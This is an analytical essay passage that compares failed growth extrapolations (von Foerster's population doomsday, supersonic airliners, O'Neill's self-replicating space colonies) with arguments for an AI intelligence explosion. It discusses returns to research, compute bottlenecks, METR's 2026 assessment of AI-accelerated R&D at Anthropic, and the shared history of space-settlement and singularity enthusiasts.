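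Von Foerster had calculated that stopping population growth would require cutting the 1960 birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. He expected this to be extraordinarily difficult and to need a deliberate control mechanism, which he called a "peoplo-stat". The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. China used coercion, but in most of the world parents came to want smaller families and had the contraceptives to limit their size. Von Foerster was right that food would not limit growth, but parents' decisions did, and his equation had no term for them.

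Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes this as the end of a loop between people and technology. More people produced more inventions, which allowed more people to live, until inventions stopped increasing the population. The machines of the Industrial Revolution replaced much human labor but not the missing inventors, though Alexander thinks AI might replace them.

### How good was the fit?

Nearly all the growth in von Foerster's population forecast lay outside his data. The forecast looked very secure because the data scattered by only about 7 percent around the curve and, as he pointed out, he was extrapolating only 4 percent beyond the period they covered. That figure is correct in years, but by his formula population doubled fewer than five times between the year 0 and 1958 and then had to double infinitely many times in the next 69 years.

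He also tested the equation on the past. Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, and by 1960 the error was down to about 10. The error shrank mainly because the date was getting nearer, rather than because the method was becoming more accurate. In each case, the error was between a seventh and a quarter of the time then remaining.

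The fit gave a date of 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years, so naming a particular Friday was showmanship, and the forecast's margin of error extends into 2032. *End of the world in 2026?* gets a reasonable fit by eye with doomsday in about 2100 and an exponent of 1.17. *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* adds the kind of limiting factor described above, named after the Belgian mathematician who introduced it, and fits the real population without a doomsday.

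It would be a little unfair to call this a failed prediction. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population and used the equation to get attention. The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, adds that von Foerster had trained as a magician, and that an early plan for the article had people "choke" to death on doomsday, which he changed to being squeezed to death. Von Foerster kept up the act, even writing a withering reply to a letter he took for criticism, which he had to revise in a hurry when Science told him that the letter was a joke. His forecast, like O'Neill's schedule for space colonies, depended on a condition that was not met. It is very weak evidence about von Foerster's judgment, but better evidence about extrapolating growth curves, because few trends have had two thousand years of data behind them,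 and this one had begun to break within three years of publication.

### Cegłowski's airliner

Population growth slowed because people stopped wanting large families. Maciej Cegłowski tells a similar story about speed in *Web Design* (Idle Words, 2014), a talk to web designers. He imagines a Boeing engineer in 1965 trying to picture air travel fifty years later. When the engineer was a boy in the 1920s, airliners flew at 170 kilometers an hour. The DC-3 of the 1930s reached 333, the Stratocruiser of the 1940s 480, and the Boeing 707 of the 1950s nearly 1,000. Astronauts were training in orbit for the Moon, and Pan Am had more than 90,000 names on its reservation list for flights there.

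Boeing's best engineers were working on a supersonic transport, the 2707, which would carry passengers at about 2,900 kilometers an hour. The company left the 747 to its second-choice staff. The 747 was supposed to fill in until supersonic airliners arrived in the 1970s and then carry freight, and its hump was designed to make loading easier. An engineer at the time had reason to expect routine supersonic travel by 2014, since people around him were building the aircraft for it.

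Boeing's newest airliner in 2014, the 787, was slower than the 707, even though engineers knew how to build faster planes. The Valkyrie bomber and the SR-71 spy plane flew at three times the speed of sound, and Concorde carried paying passengers across the Atlantic for a quarter of a century. Cegłowski gives three reasons why airliners stopped getting faster.

Aircraft first ran into diminishing returns. Flying faster required exotic materials and enormous amounts of fuel to push the air out of the way, and each increase in speed saved less time. New York is about 5,500 kilometers from London. At 170 kilometers an hour, ignoring stops for fuel, the trip takes 32 hours. At 900 it takes 6, and at 2,900 a little under 2. The first improvement saves 26 hours and the second saves 4, although the second is harder to engineer.

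Supersonic flight also had side effects. The Air Force flew supersonic aircraft over Oklahoma City for six months and found that people mind constant sonic booms. The exhaust threatened the ozone layer. Besides, existing aircraft were good enough. Cegłowski had just flown from Switzerland to San Francisco in eleven hours for about $1,000. The flight was boring and uncomfortable, but few people would pay much more to save a few hours. He thinks the designers were so absorbed in the technology that they forgot to ask, "what are we building this for?"

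Supersonic passenger flight is a more useful comparison for a skeptic than most of the predicted space colonies, because it was tried. Engineers built the aircraft and airlines sold tickets, but the trend toward faster flight still stopped. The case also shows that a working prototype is weak evidence of how a technology will develop over the next fifty years.

Cegłowski then argued that the same thing was happening to computers. Until about 2005, each new processor ran at a higher clock speed, so it completed more steps per second. Then Intel tried to build a 7-gigahertz chip and found that it gave off 150 watts of heat, so the company put several slower processors, or cores, on each chip instead. Meanwhile, customers moved from desktops to laptops and phones and did not mind that these were less powerful. Cegłowski predicted that the internet of 2060 would look recognizably like that of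 2014.

Cegłowski was right about clock speeds, and in the same talk he called progress in AI slow and linear. But computing kept getting cheaper after clock speeds stalled. The 11,200-fold improvement that Kurzweil reports began in 2005, the year Cegłowski says the trouble started. Computers were powerful enough for people writing letters, but AI developers soon wanted far more computing power than anyone could supply.

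### When a new technology takes over

Kurzweil could answer Cegłowski with his cascade of S-curves, in which a new technology takes over as each old one levels off. In computing, electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, relays to vacuum tubes, tubes to transistors, and single transistors to integrated circuits, and the cost kept falling. Something similar happened after 2005, when chipmakers turned from making cores faster to running more of them in parallel.

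The reply that a new technology takes over when an old one levels off has held for computing so far, but Stine had already made the same argument about speed. He saw that the speeds of the horse, the train and the airplane had each leveled off and that something faster had always followed, and this was central to his case for infinite speed. The rocket was the latest in the series when he wrote, and no successor to it has carried people since. Even if new technologies have replaced old ones for thousands of years, that doesn't guarantee another replacement.

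Going much faster called for a successor to the rocket. A rocket has to carry the fuel it will burn later, so its launch mass grows exponentially with its target speed. With the best chemical fuels, every additional 4.4 kilometers per second multiplies the launch mass by about 2.7. Doubling Apollo 10's speed of 11 kilometers per second with the same capsule would take a rocket about twelve times as heavy, not counting the extra tanks and engines. Physics allows much higher speeds, since Apollo 10 traveled at less than a twenty-thousandth of the speed of light, but nobody had an affordable way to reach them.

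Airliners had a successor, but too few people wanted it. In other cases, a new technology takes over but improves something else. Cegłowski notes that hard drive capacity had grown even faster than the number of transistors on a chip, but buyers then switched to flash memory, which held less but was faster and sturdier. Someone extrapolating capacity would have been wrong about the storage in people's laptops, though it had improved in ways they cared about more. For batteries, no new chemistry had improved energy storage by 2014 the way the transistor improved computing, and phones lasted longer mainly because their processors used less power.

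Even the switch to many cores only partly continued the earlier growth in speed. Older software did not automatically run faster on the new chips, because programmers had to divide the work among the cores, and some work can't be divided. If a tenth of a program has to run one step at a time, no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. Neural networks, the programs behind today's AI, suit such chips very well because they consist largely of multiplications that can be done at the same time. The trend continued almost unchanged for them, but slowed sharply for many other programs.

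Computing also had a commercial advantage over speed. Each fall in its price brought in new customers, from governments to companies to households, and their money paid for the next improvement. Most of the money for going faster than jets came from governments, and it depended on a contest that ended. The argument from successive technologies is therefore more persuasive for computing than it was for speed, provided that customers keep buying each improvement. At the pace of Kurzweil's figures, computing power per dollar has to double about fifteen more times between 2024 and 2045. That is a little more than in the previous two decades, and it may require at least one more change of technology.

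Stine's essay also includes a curve of this kind for computers. He estimated that the human brain has four billion circuits and thought engineers might match that number in a computer by 1970, perhaps by linking many machines together. The brain actually has about 86 billion neurons, each much more complex than a transistor, and a single chip did not reach four billion transistors until around 2012. But transistor counts have kept growing, and the largest AI processors now have more than 200 billion each. The speed of human travel has not grown in the same way. The astronauts of Artemis II returned to Earth slightly slower than those of Apollo 10 did in 1969.

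## Colonies that build colonies and AI that builds AI

Stine expected speed to keep rising because somebody would always invent a faster vehicle. O'Neill had a mechanism for growth in which colonies would build other colonies. He assumed that from about 2014, the workforce of a "parent" colony could build a "daughter" in six years, and then both could build again. After ten doublings, one colony in 2014 would become about a thousand by 2074. His budget already relied on colonies helping to build colonies. Workers at Model 1 would make most of Model 2's parts from lunar material, so Model 2 would cost only about a tenth more than Model 1 while housing ten to twenty times as many people.

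In Good's intelligence explosion, machines design machines, just as colonies would build colonies. In both cases, growth can sustain itself only as far as the system can supply what it needs, and a small shortfall can matter a great deal.

### The parts a factory cannot make

NASA explored the idea most thoroughly in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, a 1980 summer study. Its engineers designed a robotic factory for the Moon that would grow from a "seed" of about 100 tons. Robots would dig up lunar soil, extract useful elements, make parts and assemble them into a second factory within about a year. After ten years of doubling, 100 tons of cargo would have become about 100,000 tons of machinery.

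The engineers used "closure" to mean the degree to which such a system can make its own parts. They asked whether the factory could make every kind of part it needed, in sufficient quantity and fast enough. Complete closure is very hard, because a factory that makes computer chips needs chip-making machines, which need thousands of specialized parts. The practical answer was to import a few items that are light but difficult to make, such as electronics and precision instruments. Nobody has built the factory. The nearest thing on Earth may be RepRap, a 3D printer that prints many of its own plastic parts but needs someone to supply the motors and chips and assemble it.

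O'Neill's first colony would have had high closure by weight, with 98 percent of its 500,000 tons coming from the Moon and the other 10,000 tons from Earth. But at that rate, 1,000 colonies would need 10 million tons from Earth. Even the 10,000 tons for one colony is more than SpaceX had put into orbit in total by March 2026, and most of SpaceX's cargo went no farther than low orbit.

Suppose rockets can never deliver more than 100,000 tons a year to L5. The number of colonies grows exponentially at first. Once the colonies need all the freight, they can add only a fixed number of new colonies each year, so growth becomes linear.

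| Closure by mass | Tons from Earth per colony | Most new colonies per year | Years of free doubling from one colony |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 10,000 | 10 | 39 |
| 99% | 5,000 | 20 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 500 | 200 | 65 |
| 100% | 0 | no limit from freight | no limit from freight |

Halving the imported share or doubling the number of rockets adds only one more doubling, or six years of growth. The imported 2 percent therefore determines how fast the colonies can grow in the long run, even though they make the other 98 percent themselves.

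O'Neill had a partial answer, since he expected later colonies to get hydrogen from asteroids. Hydrogen for making water accounted for 5,400 of the 10,000 tons, so this would cut the imports to 4,600 tons and gain about seven years. The remainder was mostly a power plant, structures, tools and specially made hardware. He thought shipments from Earth would eventually shrink to people and small products such as computers.

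Most of the colonists would also have to come from Earth, because a population that doubles every six years grows by 12 percent a year, about three times as fast as births have ever made a country grow. This suited O'Neill, who wanted to relieve crowding on Earth. Labor was a bigger problem. He calculated that building Model 1 would require 42 tons per worker-year, about the same as a large bridge. The roomiest of the later colonies would require up to 5,000 tons per worker-year, 25 times what a highly automated Australian mining town achieved. He suspected that very few people would be involved by then, since construction meant repeating the same steps thousands of times, which made it "ideally suited to automation". His six-year doubling thus depended on robots that nobody had built, as well as on freight.

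### How much progress a doubling of research buys

AI software can copy itself perfectly as long as there are chips to run it on. But Good's argument depends on AI building better models, and copying a model doesn't improve it. Progress toward better models depends on how much improvement each doubling of research effort produces, and on whether AI can supply that effort.

Economists who study a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves through better software without more chips, use a number called r, the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is the number of times AI software doubles in quality when total research effort doubles once. If AI does all the research, and software twice as good does twice as much of it, then progress accelerates when r is more than 1, because each doubling of effort more than doubles the quality of the software, which then does more than twice as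 much research. Progress slows down when r is less than 1.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) works out the condition when people still do some of the tasks. In simplified form, let A be the level of AI technology, g its growth rate and R the capacity for research. Then

g is proportional to Rᵏ / Aᵇ

where k is less than 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and b measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as A rises. If a 1 percent improvement in AI raises research capacity by e percent, then R grows as Aᵉ and g as A^(ke − b). Growth accelerates when the exponent is positive, which is the condition

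r = ke / b > 1

If k is 0.6, e is 1 and b is 0.4, r is 1.5 and each doubling of AI takes 13 percent less time than the one before. When the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many fit into just under eight years, which is hyperbolic growth again. With b at 0.8 and the same first doubling, r is 0.75, each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the one before, and the tenth takes three and a half years.

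Tasks that only people can do affect r through e. In the long run, e is the smaller of two numbers. One is the rate at which better software makes a given set of chips more productive. The other is m/(1 − s), where m is how quickly the human-only share of the work shrinks as AI improves, and s is how easily the work AI can do substitutes for the work it can't (s is below 1 here). If people are slow to hand over some essential task, m/(1 − s) is small. In the example with r at 1.5, it would only have to fall from 1 to 0.6 to bring r down to 0.9. Even if the AI were superb at everything else, there would be no explosion, just as the colonies could run short of freight even with unlimited lunar aluminum.

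Estimates of r are mostly above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites work by Ho and Whitfill that found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI, and concludes that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion. But 1.2 is uncomfortably close to 1 for an estimate based on limited data and simplified models. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar complaint and calls for experiments instead of more modeling. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some assumptions could change estimates of software progress by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that much of this progress came from better data, or from a few changes that help mainly in large training runs. If so, many AI researchers sharing a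 fixed supply of chips would have less to discover than past progress implies.

Researchers need computing power (compute) to test their ideas, so it matters a great deal whether clever researchers can get by with fewer or smaller tests. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to measure this and got two opposite answers. In its baseline model, research labor and compute substitute for each other easily, so AI could speed up research with the chips already available. In an alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they hardly substitute at all, so ten times as many researchers with the same compute would add little. The data don't show which model is right, so compute remains the best candidate for AI's missing 2 percent.

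### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that an intelligence explosion is unlikely and that defenders of the idea have not met the burden of proof. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, which Riley Harris summarizes on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argues that good ideas get harder to find, that any slow component can hold up the rest, and that physical and financial limits eventually apply. He adds that better hardware produces disappointing gains in intelligence. Between 1972 and 2022 the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing has produced only linear gains in performance.

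His example of ideas getting harder is Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014 the industry sustained that pace only by using far more money and labor, and by one estimate the productivity of its research fell by a factor of 18. Even with that decline, each doubling of research effort yielded about five doublings of hardware, since hardware doubled about 21 times in those years and effort about four times. If computers had been doing the research, and each doubling of hardware had doubled their research capacity, r would have been about 5 and progress would have accelerated rapidly.

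Humans did the research behind Moore's law, so its figure is only a partial answer. Thorstad's point about disappointing gains matters here because r falls below 1, even in this favorable case, if a doubling of hardware raises research capacity by less than about a fifth of a doubling. But a company with twice the hardware can also run twice as many AI researchers, each as good as before, and linear gains at chess are weak evidence of how much they would accomplish together.

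Thorstad also examines arguments for an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that increases in intelligence bring at least proportional increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He pointed to Alan Turing, whose small advantage in intelligence over other people helped produce the computer. Thorstad replies that this shows at most that the proposal is sometimes true, whereas an explosion requires it to remain true. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent but did not design a computer. Bostrom argued that roughly constant effort had doubled computing capacity every 18 months, so a growing effort from machines would do even better, but the earlier effort had not been constant.

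These criticisms are sound. The first also applies to estimates of r from past data, because an r of 1.5 over the past decade doesn't guarantee the same value over the next.

In the discussion below Harris's summary, one critic replies that standard models of economic growth predict hyperbolic growth even when ideas get harder to find, if AI can replace most workers and people can turn economic output into more AI. A defender of the paper answers that diminishing returns were never supposed to be decisive. The defender also distinguishes accelerating growth, whose rate keeps rising and which would be an explosion, from accelerated growth, which has only jumped to a higher rate.

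Others object to the bottleneck argument. They say developers who run short of data can spend compute on producing more, or look for methods that need less, so a shortage of one input need not stop progress. This is a good reply to anyone who treats each input as a separate limit, but it assumes that one input can substitute for another, which the studies of compute could not establish. Another commenter points out that bottlenecks did not prevent superhuman performance at chess and Go, and asks what evidence, short of an intelligence explosion, would persuade Thorstad. Some such evidence existed by the end of 2026.

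### The acceleration at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

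The public part of the case relies mainly on an index that combines models' scores on many benchmarks. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analysis choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The result also partly depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could still see one jump and otherwise steady progress.

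Such an index favors tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. METR also suspects that Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, which would make any later pace look impressive. On the other hand, some growth rates had recently risen again, and METR may have given that too little weight.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, but gives other causes a large role in late 2025. This is plausible, because a change of technique can also speed up progress. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared four measures and found an acceleration in three. This fitted the arrival of "reasoning" models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering and improved two to three times as fast as other models.

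Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that compute for experiments matters too, not just training compute. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them more of it. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. To double progress, AI would have to multiply labor by about 3.5 if compute for experiments stayed fixed, but only by 2 if that compute also doubled. Tadepalli calculates that this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. His figure is also uncertain, because he infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, but that compute may be comparable to a colony's imports. If the faster research needed a matching supply of new chips, AI did not produce the acceleration by itself.

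Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, reasons in the other direction, from the doubled pace of progress to how much faster research labor must have become. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that capabilities depend on training compute as well as software. Doubling overall progress without extra growth in compute therefore requires software to improve two to three times as fast. Improving software takes both labor and experiments to test ideas. If the two matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the figure may now be about ten.

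Anthropic employees told METR that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That agrees well with Cotra's estimate, but the answers came from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Estimates of the productivity gain needed to double the pace also vary widely. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* put it at about 5 times, and took Anthropic's own statements to imply about 40. If the gain needed was 40 times, a 12-fold gain would not have doubled the pace.

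The amount of code merged is a more objective measure. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, finds that every economic model he tried implies that coding agents at least doubled researchers' output. He has to assume that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be, which is doubtful when machines can produce lines so easily.

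Outsiders can't check the best of this evidence, which is its largest problem. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR admits that readers must trust its judgment more than they should have to. It took no payment for the work and wasn't promoting its own product, but even its staff disagreed about how to interpret the data.

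### Anthropic's filing and Google's index

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress "dramatically accelerated" by AI. As Cotra explains it, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. On November 10, Anthropic stated in its amended S-1, the filing for its stock offering, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models", so the claim is mostly a forecast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July.

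Investors have reason to care about that forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October version as making recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", the core of the business plan. Like NASA with the Shuttle, Anthropic is making predictions about something it is selling, but a company that misleads investors in a securities filing risks being sued.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, without significant acceleration, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and Google attributed this to more compute and investment. Yet in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu,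 a senior executive at DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International.

The two statements from Google can both be true. The index measured how fast the models improved, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave an opinion about why they improved. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab may need increasing help from AI just to maintain its old pace. The index would then show steady improvement even as the people doing the work felt that AI was contributing a great deal. Kavukcuoglu also made his remark at least a month later, and he gave no figure that would show whether the pace had changed.

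Google's and Anthropic's results are harder to reconcile. They used different indexes, and Anthropic may have automated more of its research or had more room to catch up. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers falls between the two. On this evidence, AI has probably accelerated research at Anthropic, though outsiders can't measure well by how much, and the effect is not yet visible at Google, which also uses AI heavily.

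Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study and is not confident in that conclusion. A doubled pace is only accelerated growth, in the sense Thorstad's defender uses. Cotra counters that because ideas keep getting harder, AI's help has to keep increasing just to sustain the doubled pace, so a full year at that pace would mean AI's contribution had been growing.

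O'Neill had no such data, because nobody built a parent colony to test whether it could produce a daughter in six years or what it would still need from Earth. AI already does part of the work of building AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, and companies can measure the result. That makes recursive self-improvement much less speculative than self-building colonies were, but it doesn't settle whether r is above 1. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and sustaining Moore's law still took an ever larger research effort. METR's main estimate compares two periods, before and after October 2025. If r is above 1 and AI can take over the remaining human tasks, progress should be faster still in the next period, even without a matching increase in compute for experiments.

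## The people and beliefs the two visions share

Colonies that build colonies and machines that design machines are similar ideas, and some critics say this is because the same people promoted both. If so, it is fair to count those people's missed dates for space settlement against their predictions about AI. The historical evidence supports the critics' claim for a small group of enthusiasts and for Kurzweil's version of the singularity, but not for Good's.

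In *The Visioneers*, the historian W. Patrick McCray traced the links through California. He uses the word "visioneers" for people like O'Neill, who imagined a transformed society and also did detailed engineering to support it. In a shorter account, *California Dreamin'* (2012), McCray observes that visioneers usually asked whether something was possible and rarely whether anyone needed it or would pay for it. He sees the same habit in the mainstream scientists who promoted supersonic airliners.

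### From the L5 Society to nanotechnology

Keith and Carolyn Henson, who ran a small electronics firm in Tucson, founded the L5 Society in August 1975 with the help of O'Neill's mailing list. The society's stated goal was to disband at a mass meeting in a space colony. Michaud's *Reaching for the High Frontier* (1986) puts its membership at 126 in November 1975 and about 9,500 in 1984, although McCray thinks it never had many more than 5,000. O'Neill kept his distance, and in 1984 he referred to the Hensons as "those people in Arizona".

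K. Eric Drexler is the main link between O'Neill's circle and the people who later talked about the singularity. As a student at MIT he commented on a draft of O'Neill's 1974 article, and he later became O'Neill's research assistant and an active member of L5's board. Around 1980 his interests shifted from asteroid mining and solar sails to what he called molecular engineering, in which tiny machines would build things atom by atom. His 1986 book on the subject, *Engines of Creation*, popularized the word "nanotechnology" and discussed AI, life extension and space. That year he and Christine Peterson, his wife and a fellow L5 activist, founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto. According to McCray, they recruited first from the pro-space movement and then drew in many of Silicon Valley's programmers.

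Kurzweil's singularity depends partly on Drexler's idea, because he expects billions of microscopic robots, called nanobots, to enhance people's bodies and brains. This dependence is more useful to a skeptic than a list of shared members, because if nanobots are much harder to make than Drexler thought, Kurzweil's merger of people and machines will probably be late as well. Nobody has built such robots, and Reason's *Premature Prophets* notes that official nanotechnology turned instead to products such as sunscreens and tennis balls. Good's argument doesn't need nanobots, and it didn't come from the space movement, since Good published it several years before O'Neill gave his students the problem of housing people in space.

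### Membership and resemblance

Several other people had a documented role in both space settlement and either AI or the attempt to escape death. Some of them supported cryonics, the practice of freezing people when they die in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

| Person | Space settlement | AI or life extension |
|---|---|---|
| Marvin Minsky | A governor of the National Space Society, L5's successor | AI pioneer at MIT; taught Kurzweil and Drexler; advocated cryonics |
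| Keith Henson | Co-founder and first president of L5 | Came to support cryonics in 1985 |
| Timothy Leary | Brought early members into L5 | Campaigned for higher intelligence and longer life |
| Peter Diamandis | Founded the X Prize, which rewarded private spaceflight | Started Singularity University with Kurzweil |

Minsky, a governor of the National Space Society, was involved in the merger that created it and attended its conferences, according to the society's *NSS Pays Tribute to Late NSS Governor Dr. Marvin Minsky*. Drexler persuaded Henson about cryonics, according to IEEE.tv's *Keith Henson*. As early as the 1970s, Leary, the former advocate of LSD, joined the two visions in the slogan SMI²LE, which stood for space migration, intelligence increase and life extension. O'Neill was careful to keep away from Leary too.

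In the 1990s, the Extropians, an online group of libertarians who wanted technology to free people from their biological limits, shared many of these interests. *a double feature on the extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists as prominent members Drexler, Minsky, Bostrom, Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for warning about superintelligent AI. In 1995, Drexler and six others estimated when people would have indefinite lifespans and when self-reproducing machines would be consuming asteroids. Another member, Nick Szabo, wrote in an essay quoted by Bitcoin Magazine that space colonization would "emerge from the work we do now" on Earth.

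These links are real, but they can't show how common the overlap was, because the people described here were chosen for their involvement in both movements. American pro-space groups claimed some 40,000 members in 1980, and most of them may never have thought about machine intelligence. Other links are only suggestive. Singularity University opened in 2009 at NASA's Ames Research Center, where O'Neill's supporters had held their summer studies, but a shared location is weak evidence of shared beliefs.

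Some of today's founders pay for both rockets and AI. Musk's rockets and his AI models now belong to one company. The Space Review's *The Visioneers* mentions that Jeff Bezos spoke up for space colonies in his high school graduation speech in 1982. He later founded the rocket company Blue Origin, and Amazon, which he also founded, has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. But Amazon sells computing to AI developers, and Musk wants to launch satellites that run AI, so ordinary business reasons could explain much of this overlap.

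The overlap also affects how to count predictions. If largely the same people promoted space colonies, nanobots and cryonics, the three failures a skeptic might list are closer to one. Similarly, agreement among Drexler, Minsky and Kurzweil is weaker evidence for believers than agreement among three independent people would be, because Minsky taught the other two.

### Salvation by technology

Becker argues more broadly in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that both visions express a belief in salvation by technology. Superintelligent AI is supposed to carry people to a paradise among the stars and free them from every limit, including death. In Hendrix's interview with him, *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense* (2025), he calls this belief "almost a religious faith" and says it offers technology executives "moral absolution", since it implies that what makes them rich also saves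 humanity. He traces it to eugenics and to Christian beliefs about a coming perfect age, "filtered through bad readings of science fiction".

Becker's best example is climate change. He says Altman has suggested building a superintelligent machine and asking it for a solution. Becker replies that people already have most of the technology they need but lack the political agreement to use it, and that a machine could get around this only by taking over the world. Michaud notes that O'Neill similarly offered space colonies as an answer to energy shortages, pollution and crowding, and even suggested that they could help prevent wars over territory. Suspicion is reasonable when one invention is supposed to solve so many problems, because each promise needs its own evidence.

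Becker also points out that growth has to end. At 3 percent a year, humanity's energy use would equal the Sun's entire output in a little over a thousand years. This is a sound objection to promises of endless growth, but it doesn't affect a forecast for 2045. He went too far in April 2025 when he said that no science supports the industry's claims about AI, and METR's evidence that AI has sped up research at Anthropic makes his statement even harder to defend.

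Others saw religion in these visions before Becker did. Stross, whose essays attack both, has compared the singularity to Russian Cosmism, a movement that grew out of the teachings of Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Moscow librarian. Fedorov, a devout Orthodox Christian, thought that humanity's common task was to resurrect everyone who had ever died by scientific means, and to settle other worlds to make room for them. The young Konstantin Tsiolkovsky studied in Fedorov's library and later worked out the basic mathematics of rockets. He also drew up a 14-point plan for space, which ends with human society and its members becoming perfect. In 1929 the British scientist J. D. Bernal combined both visions in one book, in which people live in spheres that orbit the Sun and merge their bodies with machines.

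In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, finds that the writings of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses. A new world replaces a flawed one, and believers live there in better bodies, which in the AI version are robots or software. On the space side, the anthropologist Stephen Thompson somewhat mockingly called O'Neill the "prophet" of a revitalization movement, meaning a deliberate effort to build a more satisfying culture. Michaud thought that many L5 members wouldn't object to that definition. It would also fit many political parties, so it is little help in judging whether a colony would work.

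Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation is correct, and he expected the first flight into space in 2017, sixty years after Sputnik actually launched. His case is evidence against the idea that a religious background makes a forecast too hopeful.

### The Maes-Garreau law

A more testable version of the charge is that forecasters place the great event just before they expect to die. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013), the roboticist Rodney Brooks traced the idea to a 1993 conference in Austria. His former colleague Pattie Maes had compared the dates people predicted for downloading human minds into computers with the dates those people would turn seventy. The dates matched in every case. The writer Kevin Kelly combined this with a similar observation by the journalist Joel Garreau and, in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, proposed a law that most favorable predictions about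 future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. He admitted that he hadn't looked at many other predictions to confirm it.

Space enthusiasts seem to fit. O'Neill hoped to retire in space, and in 1977 Drexler wrote, "I probably won't die on this planet". *Brief History of the L5 Society* (Brandt-Erichsen, 1994) describes members as generally expecting to live in space themselves. Wishful thinking may explain these expectations, but so may the kind of people who chose to join. Brandt-Erichsen, a longtime officer of the society, at first passed over a book on space colonies because he assumed they were 200 years away. He joined after deciding that people could start building them immediately. Someone who still thought it would take 200 years had much less reason to join, so the society would have filled up with people who expected colonies soon even if hope had not affected anyone's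 judgment.

If everyone expected human-level AI in the year they turned 80, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of 50 years and a 70-year-old a wait of 10, and the correlation between age and predicted wait would be −1. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 in a set of forecasts collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of AI. Age therefore accounts for about 0.03 percent of the variation in predicted waits, and AI Impacts concludes that the law probably doesn't hold for human-level AI.

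Maes may still have been right about her own sample, since people who hope to download their minds have an unusually strong interest in the date. Kelly's wording is also very easy to satisfy, because any healthy 40-year-old who expects AI in 20 years expects it within their own lifetime, whatever their reasons. Kurzweil would be 97 in 2045, though he expects medical advances to keep him alive. Stine was in his early thirties when he predicted that people born after 2000 would live forever, so he was born too early to be included in his own prediction.

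### When a motive is evidence

In *The penalty of Adams*, a furious reply to Becker, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) accuses him of two contradictions. He says Becker calls superintelligence impossible but demands laws to prevent it, and insists that people will never leave Earth but worries about what space settlement will cost. The accusation is weaker than it sounds, because people can waste a fortune on a machine that never works, and a company can do a lot of harm while failing to build what it promised.

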